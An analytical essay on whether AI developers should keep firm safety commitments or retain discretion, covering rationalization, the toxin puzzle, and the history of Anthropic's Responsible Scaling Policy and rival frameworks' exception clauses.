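The company finds 66 cases for breaking the rule persuasive, and 18 of them are correct. A persuasive case therefore raises the chance that breaking is right only from 20 to 27 per cent. If the company follows its arguments, it breaks the rule wrongly 48 times and keeps it wrongly twice, for a total loss of 490, or 4.9 per occasion. If it always keeps the rule, it is wrong 20 times, for a total loss of 100. The judge breaks the rule wrongly only 8 times, and so does slightly better by following the arguments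 than by always keeping the rule.

Given these stakes, breaking the rule makes sense only if the chance that breaking it is right exceeds two-thirds. For a persuasive case to raise that chance from 20 per cent to two-thirds, it must be at least eight times as likely to turn up when breaking is right as when it is wrong. The judge's cases are nine times as likely, but the company's are only one and a half times as likely. The decision depends on how often the company would have found an equally convincing argument if breaking were wrong, not on how convincing it finds this one.

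The judge does only slightly better by following arguments than by keeping the rule. If a persuasive case misled the judge on 12 per cent of the occasions when breaking the rule was wrong, instead of 10, keeping it would be better. The company does much better by keeping the rule. The loss from keeping it wrongly would have to be about 27, more than five times the figure in the example, before the company did better by following its arguments. The loss could be that large if the rule stopped the company from preventing a disaster.

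A company needs to bind itself in advance because, when the time comes, it will probably think it is the disinterested judge. If it knew its own error rate, it could work out the 27 per cent and would keep to the rule without a prior commitment. Yudkowsky's critics suggest that a person should simply correct for her bias and then do whatever seems best. He replies that the correction may be biased too. Kunda's review supports him, since the people she describes were unaware of their own bias. Experiments on self-serving judgment suggest that interested and disinterested judges do differ, but they don't measure how often a board would err when deciding about its own model.

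### Rules that many people have to keep

Even someone who could trust her own judgment may have reason to keep a firm rule. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander considers the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Most people who think a killing would do good are wrong. A few brilliant forecasters may be right, but far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are. The only stable arrangement is for everyone to hold back, including those who are right. Similarly, several AI developers could each believe they are the most careful, so an exception for the most careful developer would let all of them go ahead.

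Alexander struggles to say when such a rule stops applying. He would excuse people from a norm that has broken down so badly that keeping it means losing to opponents who ignore it. Ukraine needn't disband its army just because the world would be better if every country did. But he admits that people who want to break a norm will be quick to claim it has broken down, and he can't say how much they must be losing before they may break it. Almost any AI developer with fast-moving rivals could claim this exception.

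*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that people who support a dangerous AI company break a rule only if they believe the company is likely to cause great harm. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it offers little protection against rationalization, because anyone who persuades herself that the company is safe is no longer bound by the rule. One commenter answered that a rule must also apply when the person following it thinks it gives the wrong result. OpenAI's assist clause has the same weakness, because in practice it depends on what OpenAI believes about a rival's progress.

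Some promises are useful only because no argument will persuade the person who made them to break them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a murderer who tells a priest in confession that he plans to kill again. If priests broke the seal of confession whenever they had a good enough reason, the murderer wouldn't have come, and the priest would have had no chance to dissuade him. In *Seq Rerun Prices or Bindings?*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's view, a commenter objects to adding "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise, because the promises would then have too little force.

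### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

The priest has already heard the confession by the time he has to decide whether to stay silent. The philosopher Gregory Kavka isolated this difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she qualifies, she will have the money before the afternoon, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. She may not arrange any outside penalty for failing to drink.

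In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a woman will receive a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon, whether or not she then drinks it. She knows at midnight that by the afternoon drinking it can gain her nothing. Kavka concluded that she can't form the intention just because having it would pay, since people can intend only what they expect to have reason to do. If he is right, a clear-sighted actor cannot sincerely make some promises. A company might win public trust by promising to help a rival, then find when the time comes that it has already had the benefit and has no further reason to help.

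Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) offers a solution he calls resolute choice. A resolute person chooses the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out because she adopted it, even at a step where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. She doesn't need a commitment device, and she doesn't have to settle for a second-best plan as Strotz's consistent planner does, so she does better by her own standards. If she can be resolute about drinking the toxin, she gets a million dollars and is ill for a day.

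Critics reply that when the glass is in front of her, she can still pour it away and keep the money. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), the philosopher Michael Bratman says he thinks that whether it is rational to stick to a plan depends partly on whether the person expects to regret doing so. Someone who sticks to a plan to refuse a second glass of wine will be glad the next day, whereas someone who drinks the toxin will wish she hadn't.

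The company in the worked example is closer to the wine drinker than to Kavka's woman, who knows that drinking the toxin is pointless. The company only believes that it should break its rule, and that belief is wrong 73 per cent of the time. The case for firmness against rationalization therefore doesn't depend on solving Kavka's puzzle, though the case for making promises purely to influence other people may. The assist clause could serve both purposes. OpenAI could gain trust by making the promise, and carrying it out would give the leading project more time for testing. If OpenAI still cared about that when the time came, it would have a reason to help.

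### The charge of rule worship

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some defenders of moral rules of "rule worship". He argued that if the whole point of a rule is that following it usually does good, it is superstitious to follow it when one knows that breaking it would do more good.

Yudkowsky shares Smart's view that prohibitions are justified by their results, but he thinks people are rarely in a position to know that breaking one would have better results. If a philosopher stipulates that killing one innocent person will certainly save five, he suggests replying that a human being can't have that kind of certainty. He concedes that this reply is a dodge, because people sometimes do have to make such choices. He was also unsure whether he could endorse an injunction that held no matter what a person knew.

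Smart's charge succeeds against anyone who would keep a rule regardless of the evidence, but it is much weaker against a rule that excludes only arguments from people who would gain by breaking it. In the worked example, a disinterested judge's view was good enough evidence to justify a breach, and the company could act on it without trusting its own arguments. Such a rule is less firm, but it still protects against rationalization.

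Firm personal rules can also harm the person who keeps them. Ainslie traces compulsion to the same mechanism that makes such rules work. Someone who sees every exception as the start of a collapse may keep a rule long after it has stopped helping her.

### Whether the commitment was itself a rationalization

The argument for firmness assumes that the earlier decision deserves more trust than the later one. Alexander's Gandhi example shows why someone might dispute this. After five pills, Gandhi would like to swear a new oath at 90 per cent, and he could defend it with the same reasoning he used for 95. Alexander sides with the original Gandhi because readers share his horror of murder. They have no such obvious reason to side with a company's earlier decision, since the company had interests of its own when it made the promise. It may have wanted to attract staff, reassure the public or put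 pressure on competitors.

A bad enough rule reverses the result of the worked example. If breaking the rule were right on 70 occasions in 100 instead of 20, always keeping it would lead to an average loss of 3.5 per occasion, while even the interested company would lose only 2.15 by following its arguments. With the original losses and error rates, the company does better by trusting its later judgment only if breaking the rule is right on more than about 57 per cent of occasions, so the people who wrote the rule would have to be badly wrong. They can reduce that risk by having someone with no stake in the rule review it when nothing depends on the answer.

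A company that promises restraint to improve its reputation is more likely to make the rule too weak than too strict. It gets most of the credit when it makes the promise, and vague terms limit what it must give up later. OpenAI gave up little by adopting the assist clause in 2018, and the wording is so vague that the company could reject every argument for breaking the promise and still never help a rival.

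## The case for keeping discretion

Critics of OpenAI's assist clause say it promises too little. Anthropic decided that its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised too much, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The RSP is the voluntary framework Anthropic uses to manage catastrophic risks from its models.

The change rests on the view that whoever makes a promise usually knows less than whoever has to keep it. Supporters of firm commitments accept this drawback because they trust the later judgment even less. Supporters of discretion reply that AI changes so fast that an early promise will often require the wrong thing, and that people who see this will then waste effort complying or look for ways around the promise. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, gives the fullest statement of this view in *Responsible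 Scaling Policy v3*, a long post published on the day of the change. He had also written the Carnegie Endowment paper that recommended if-then commitments, so he was criticising a kind of policy he had done much to promote.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's first RSP, issued in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one below, and tied them to capability thresholds. Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was going to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

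Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions, and they became broader. Williams and Freund (2026) compare early versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act, if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The promise therefore already depended on what rivals did, although Anthropic put this in a footnote.

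Anthropic also relaxed some of its procedures in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one domain it hadn't designed the tests to establish the required sixfold margin of scale (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months, dropped the fixed margin, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

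The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Version | Effective from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First safety levels and promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Argued case that a model is far from a threshold, instead of tests specified in advance; new threshold for AI research; wider exception for rivals' conduct |
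| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | General promise to pause dropped; Roadmap and Risk Reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause when no rule requires it |
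| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for AI research; fully unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; public notice of redactions |

### What replaced the promise

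Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends a strict standard for any developer whose models could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, but it does promise to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and test its models' behaviour systematically.

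Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. It used to begin with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with more modest safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The change affects only future safeguards, because Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had.

Anthropic publishes a list of goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress against them. It calls the goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met this goal by 6 October, almost three months early.

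Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the more dangerous of its internal ones. In the report, the company must assess the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

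An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the published version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. Reviewers publish their findings and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publicly disagree with the company but can't stop it from training or releasing a model.

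### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give governments practices to turn into law, and bring people closer to agreement about the risks. He says getting a company to pause on its own was never a core goal, and that none of his aims required an unbreakable promise. A company might work hard to meet a public standard just to avoid the embarrassment of falling short.

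Karnofsky thinks this worked when the target was difficult but within reach. Anthropic wanted its models to resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) by users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Teams with different managers and priorities had to add filters to its products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, and decide which customers could be exempt. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have managed this without something like the RSP, though he isn't sure the result was worth so much effort.

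The targets for the next level were much harder. Karnofsky and others had derived them from what would make the risk low, without asking whether a company could achieve it. Staff understood that once a model passed certain thresholds for weapons or AI research, Anthropic would have to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from government-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for his personal best than when he aims for the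 world record.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research institute RAND, which described the fifth and highest of its security levels as "currently not possible". This supports the change less than it seems to, because the quotation doesn't show that the fourth level is out of reach. Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard with that fourth level, and Anthropic now recommends roughly the same level to the industry at the AI research threshold. Still, reaching it might have required a long pause.

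Karnofsky also points out that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would hurt the company badly and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. But heavy penalties tend to create such pressure, so someone who fears rationalization could prefer a milder rule, under which the company would lose less by admitting the truth.

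Even an honest assessment might not have settled the matter. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a costly randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that it has more powerful models by the time such studies finish.

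Suppose a company must pause unless it can show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, while governments will act only on proof that the chance is above 1 in 100. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, the company has to pause but can't persuade anyone else to. METR and Karnofsky had expected that a company that reached a threshold would have strong evidence for demanding government action. Karnofsky now thinks that companies may spend a long time unable to prove either that the risk is low enough to continue or that it is high enough for governments to act.

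Karnofsky also thinks that in those circumstances a lone pause could backfire. Outsiders would see the company as alarmist, and rivals would raise money and recruit staff more easily. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both held back but each is tempted to defect. He says some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them, which makes the claim hard to check. He also suggests that a company winning the race is better placed to propose a truce than one that has dropped out.

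One critic answered that a developer is cautious only if it acts cautiously, so a company that matches a reckless rival's pace is no longer cautious. Almost every developer could use Anthropic's argument to justify continuing, but that doesn't make the argument false. A company that stopped alone might achieve nothing.

Karnofsky wants goals to be robustly beneficial as well as ambitious and achievable. The RSP led Anthropic to put a lot of work into limiting how much data could leave its systems, so that model weights would be harder to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller measures that would have protected it against many other threats. He adds that staff who think a rule is unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose, and may turn against safety work in general.

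Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. But he has "very low confidence" that he could turn them into a dependable rule, because much depends on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing. Holton would let a company reconsider a resolution when something important has changed, but Karnofsky doubts that anyone can list the important changes in advance.

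### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that people at Anthropic had described the policy very differently. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He had been asking them about what he saw as an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. They disputed that promise but said the RSP was an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks to him had been consistent.

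Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans based on it. Habryka gives specifics about what he heard, but his account is one person's recollection and doesn't show that the company's leaders approved of what the employees said.

Critics also argued that the RSP had never been a commitment, since Anthropic could change it whenever it liked. On this view, whether Anthropic paused depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, a condition the policy did not state. Karnofsky replies that he had to push for a year to get the revision through. The board must also approve any change after consulting the Trust. Such delays make the RSP a somewhat firmer commitment device than a private resolution. They protect well against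 a sudden temptation, but less well against a self-serving belief that the people in charge sincerely hold for a year.

The two charges don't fit together easily, because Anthropic can't have broken a promise it never made. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses trust separately from the merits of the new policy, asking both how far Anthropic broke its promises and how far it benefited from people's reactions to them. A company can benefit from such reactions even if its lawyers kept every option open. If someone took a job at Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, because she believed the company would pause, Anthropic gained from her belief and she can't recover what she gave up.

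Mowshowitz's post also includes a response from Yudkowsky, who said he had never believed in the RSP and asked others to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader then asked where he had said so beforehand. The request was reasonable, since a prediction reported only after the event is open to the same doubts as a reason found only afterward.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the early texts allowed for exceptions. METR proposed an escape clause in 2023, Karnofsky included one in his Carnegie paper, and Anthropic had its footnote. These texts support Karnofsky's claim that he never wanted careful companies to slow down while others raced ahead. They help Anthropic less, because the first version of its policy had a much narrower exception and the company continued to describe the policy prominently as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models.

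Anthropic also removed the rule instead of invoking the exception. Karnofsky didn't think invoking it would obviously have been wrong, but he expected that nobody would be alarmed and that other developers would learn they could scrap their promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Those developers could draw the same lesson from the rule's removal.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the wording probably allowed the change. But Anthropic had also led people to expect that it wouldn't make this change, and some of them have good reason to feel that it broke its word.

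Williams and Freund at first viewed the revision rather negatively but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, invoke the exception while arguing that its own models added little to the danger, or drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they also think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks may weaken theirs without offering anything in return.

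They object to the second option because it would give Anthropic a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. The new policy hasn't removed that reason, since Anthropic can still use the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead. It must now disclose the argument and get approval from the board and the Trust, which makes the comparison harder to abuse, but neither body is entirely outside the company.

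### Honest learning or rationalization

The most serious objection is that the revision came from the kind of reasoning that an advance commitment should prevent. Anthropic promised to stop under certain conditions, saw those conditions approaching, and found good arguments for withdrawing the promise. The people who made the decision also had a great deal at stake. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one commenter was astonished that so few critics had mentioned what he and Dario Amodei stood to gain when the company went public. A financial interest doesn't show that his arguments are wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on his judgment.

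Karnofsky and Anthropic both stress that the change came before any danger point. Karnofsky didn't think the catastrophic risk from current models was high, and the company said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. He argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to competitors. This is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic changed the rule to release a particular model. But Anthropic could have had an incentive to change the rule well before its models reached the most burdensome thresholds, because its leaders already expected that this might happen within two years.

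Anthropic was closer to crossing one threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, it said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which concerned automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the obligation, though Anthropic had already promised risk reports on sabotage for its most capable new models.

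Karnofsky had begun pushing for a revision in February 2025, so the results for Opus 4.6 can't have been his original reason. But some of his best evidence also came after he began. At that point Anthropic hadn't yet activated its ASL-3 safeguards or spent nine months failing to establish whether the risk was high. He may have foreseen these problems or had other reasons at the time. His proposals from early 2025 would help to settle this, especially if they stated what evidence would have changed his mind.

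His arguments also differ in strength. As in the invented example of the interested company, an argument is weaker if Anthropic would probably have found it even if keeping the promise had been right. Any developer with competitors can say that pausing alone would help the careless ones, so Anthropic's use of that argument is weak evidence against keeping the promise. The argument from inconclusive tests is better, because a trial could have shown clearly whether the models were dangerous. Independent security experts could check whether the targets were unachievable.

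The direction of the changes is also evidence of whether a company is honestly learning, since it should sometimes find that its rules were too lax. Anthropic did add thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and strengthen the Trust's powers in 2026, but it more often loosened requirements when they became awkward. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it expanded the kinds of insider whose thefts its security did not have to stop. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that jailbreaks were a likelier way for large numbers of people to get unguarded access. This explanation is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it before the deadline was near.

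If Karnofsky is right that the old penalties discouraged Anthropic from admitting danger, Anthropic should have become franker once it removed them. Its Risk Reports should acknowledge high risks or crossed thresholds at about the point where outside reviewers with the same information would. If Anthropic keeps finding that its models fall just short of the thresholds, or keeps moving them, the pressure probably came from something other than the promise to pause.

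Anthropic replaced its threshold for AI research in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, models could stay below the threshold even if AI tools made progress several times faster than it would otherwise be, as long as the overall pace was steady or slowing and the models couldn't replace the whole research staff. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace wouldn't indicate, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the July change, so readers can see that the threshold moved, but they would need Anthropic's internal measurements to judge whether a model was about to cross the old one.

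Anthropic could provide better evidence without giving up much. Karnofsky could give his private document on when to pause to the Trust or an outside reviewer, who could later compare it with what the company did. Anthropic could still act as it thought best, but it would be harder for the company to change its reasons unnoticed. Williams and Freund suggest further promises that wouldn't require a pause, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also argue that if the obstacle is that companies can't stop alone, Anthropic should press harder for laws that bind all of them.

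On 30 November 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its general promise, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This supports Karnofsky's claim that dropping the promise didn't mean going ahead whatever the risk. But the announced pause concerns general release, whereas the old promise also covered training, and competitors could keep catching up most easily if Anthropic stopped training.

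## The case for commitments with written exceptions

People who take a middle view want a promise to pause to bind the company, but also to state when the company may set it aside and who has to agree. Even if Karnofsky is right that nobody can list in advance every good reason to abandon such a promise, a company can list the ones it foresees and agree on a procedure for changing the promise if others come up.

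A company that writes down its exceptions in advance chooses its acceptable excuses while it has little to gain from any of them. Suppose a climbing party agrees at breakfast to turn back at two o'clock unless another climber needs rescuing. At two o'clock, someone argues that the weather looks settled. He may be right, but the party could have listed good weather as an exception that morning and didn't, so the others can turn back without debating the forecast. The risk is that they forgot to list something that would justify going on.

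### Exceptions and revisions

An exception exempts one case from a rule, while a revision changes the rule for every later case. Suppose a company has promised to pause at some threshold, and a careless rival is about to overtake it. If the company invokes an exception, it must still pause once the rival drops out or improves its safeguards, but if it revises the promise, it no longer has to. An exception also keeps the original standard in place, so outsiders can see how far the company has fallen short of it.

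A company that claims the same exception for every new model has in effect abolished the rule. It can also change a rule by redefining one of its terms, without editing the main sentence.

### What the clauses allow

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes a demanding exception. A developer could continue past the limits in its scaling policy if it believed that the risks from other developers' progress were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would still have to run all its tests and keep working with governments on limits for every developer, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was "no longer safe". METR didn't list the public among those it must tell, though an announcement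 to the whole staff would be hard to keep secret.

The clause Karnofsky suggested a year later in his Carnegie Endowment paper is much looser. A developer could "cease adhering to these commitments" if someone who wasn't adhering to them was close to building more capable models. The rival's models needn't be dangerous, and the developer needn't try anything else first or tell anyone. Because the developer could drop the commitments altogether, the clause is closer to advance permission to revise them than to an exception. Karnofsky offered it only as a sketch and referred readers to METR for fuller wording. He hoped nobody would need it soon, because he expected the next generation of leading models to come from a few developers that had shown interest in if-then commitments.

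OpenAI added its own written exception to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for the same kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

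In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement by the start of December, so the 2025 clause is probably still in force.

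Google DeepMind had less need of an exception because its 2024 framework let the company decide case by case which safeguards each level of capability required. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition could excuse almost any departure, since Google didn't specify how many others had to take part or which protocols it might drop.

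An appendix to the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the circumstances in which Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, rather than the exceptions to a general promise to delay. A model is highly capable if it is past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. In that case it must match or exceed their overall precautions. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

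| Clause | What it permits | Who decides | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Continuing past the limits when rivals pose unacceptable risks and other remedies have failed | The developer | To staff, board and authorities: that it is invoking the clause and its scaling is no longer safe |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Dropping the commitments when a non-adhering rival is close to overtaking | The developer | Nothing |
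| OpenAI, 2025 | Lowering safeguards, but not to the rival's level | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | To the public: that it has made the adjustment |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Departing from its protocols if others don't adopt similar ones | Google DeepMind | Nothing specific to the exception |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Continuing unless it is clearly ahead or all close rivals are careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | In a Risk Report: how rivals compare, how that affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get regulation |

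These clauses differ most when a developer doesn't know enough about its rivals. Under METR's wording, a developer that can't tell whether others are dangerous has no grounds for an exception and stays paused, while under Anthropic's appendix it has no duty to delay. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to determine whether one of its scenarios applies. One duty to delay depends on clear evidence that Anthropic is far ahead, which it is unlikely to have in a close race, and a single careless competitor is enough to release it from the other. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

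The clauses also differ in how much they let the developer give up. Karnofsky points out that a reckless group could steal poorly protected model weights and run the model with few precautions. If a developer relaxed its security because of a careless rival, that rival might then steal its best model. It would be safer to suspend only the pause and keep the security requirements. None of these clauses makes that distinction explicitly, though OpenAI's sets a minimum.

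Other drafters have tried to make the condition easier to check. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer set itself a speed limit, with an exception if the limit would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". "Demonstrably" implies that the developer should be able to prove its claim to someone else.

The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an illustrative framework from METR, avoids judging rivals' conduct. It requires certain protections against theft only for models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model" on the market. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so there is little point in guarding a weaker model from thieves. Outsiders could test this condition themselves, but its wording is ambiguous. It could exempt a model as soon as any open-weight model beats it, which is presumably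 the intention, or only if every open-weight model does, which would exempt almost nothing.

### Making revision slow and awkward

Written exceptions cover only the situations a company foresaw. In other situations, the company has to be able to change the rule, and several methods can make such changes harder without forbidding them.

A notice period requires the company to publish a proposed change some time before deciding on it, which gives staff and critics a chance to find mistakes. With delayed effect, the company has already decided, but the old rule still applies for a while. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise can't be sure of receiving it. An AI company could likewise apply a weaker rule only to models it hasn't started training, so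 that the people making the change would gain nothing from it at the next launch.

Norway combines delay with a supermajority. Members of its parliament must propose a constitutional amendment before a general election, and it passes only if two-thirds vote for it after the election. A supermajority gives less protection to a small board whose members think alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five directors has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument. If they judge independently, requiring four votes instead of three lowers the chance that the board accepts it from 84 to 53 per cent. If they all rely on the same briefing and always agree, the chance is 70 per cent under either rule.

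Approval from someone who doesn't gain from the change guards against rationalization more directly, because that person has no motive to find the argument convincing. If a company also publishes its reasons, readers can check them later. For example, if it says a test has become unreliable, they can see whether it stopped using the test elsewhere. The explanation is most useful if it also states what evidence would lead the company to restore the old rule.

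A company can also ban itself from revising a rule while it is deciding whether a trigger has been met. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows why such a ban should apply only to weakening. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework while it was still assessing whether Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. The changes it described were mostly stricter, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A total ban would have delayed the stricter rules, whereas a ban on weakening would have allowed them and spared outsiders from wondering whether OpenAI was about to move the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level as the existing framework defined it.

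Anthropic uses some of these devices, including board approval, consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a public changelog. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an analysis of the October 2024 version, quotes the same rules on approval and consultation. But Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without notice. It has no supermajority requirement and no ban on weakening a rule under review. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the current rules and also proposes changes to them with the chief executive.

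Anthropic's policy leaves a larger gap by treating exceptions and revisions differently. The Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model mainly because rivals pose similar risks, but Anthropic only has to consult the Trust to change the policy. In principle, it could therefore respond to a refusal by removing the need for approval. The Trust's role in choosing the board makes this less likely, but requiring the Trust's approval for both would be simpler.

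### One promise under three revision rules

An invented example shows how much the revision rule matters. A company has promised to pause work on any model that passes a test of whether it can help make weapons, until the model's safeguards are ready. A new model passes, and the safeguards will take eight months. Each month of unnecessary delay costs $100 million. Wrongly ending the pause causes expected harm of $2 billion.

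The company then proposes to replace the test, saying it exaggerates the danger. The proposal could open with the same sentence whether the company's reason was good or bad. A good reason would be that the questions had leaked into the training data, so the model had memorised the answers. A bad one would be that a rival is about to launch and the company's staff have persuaded themselves that real attackers would be less patient than the testers.

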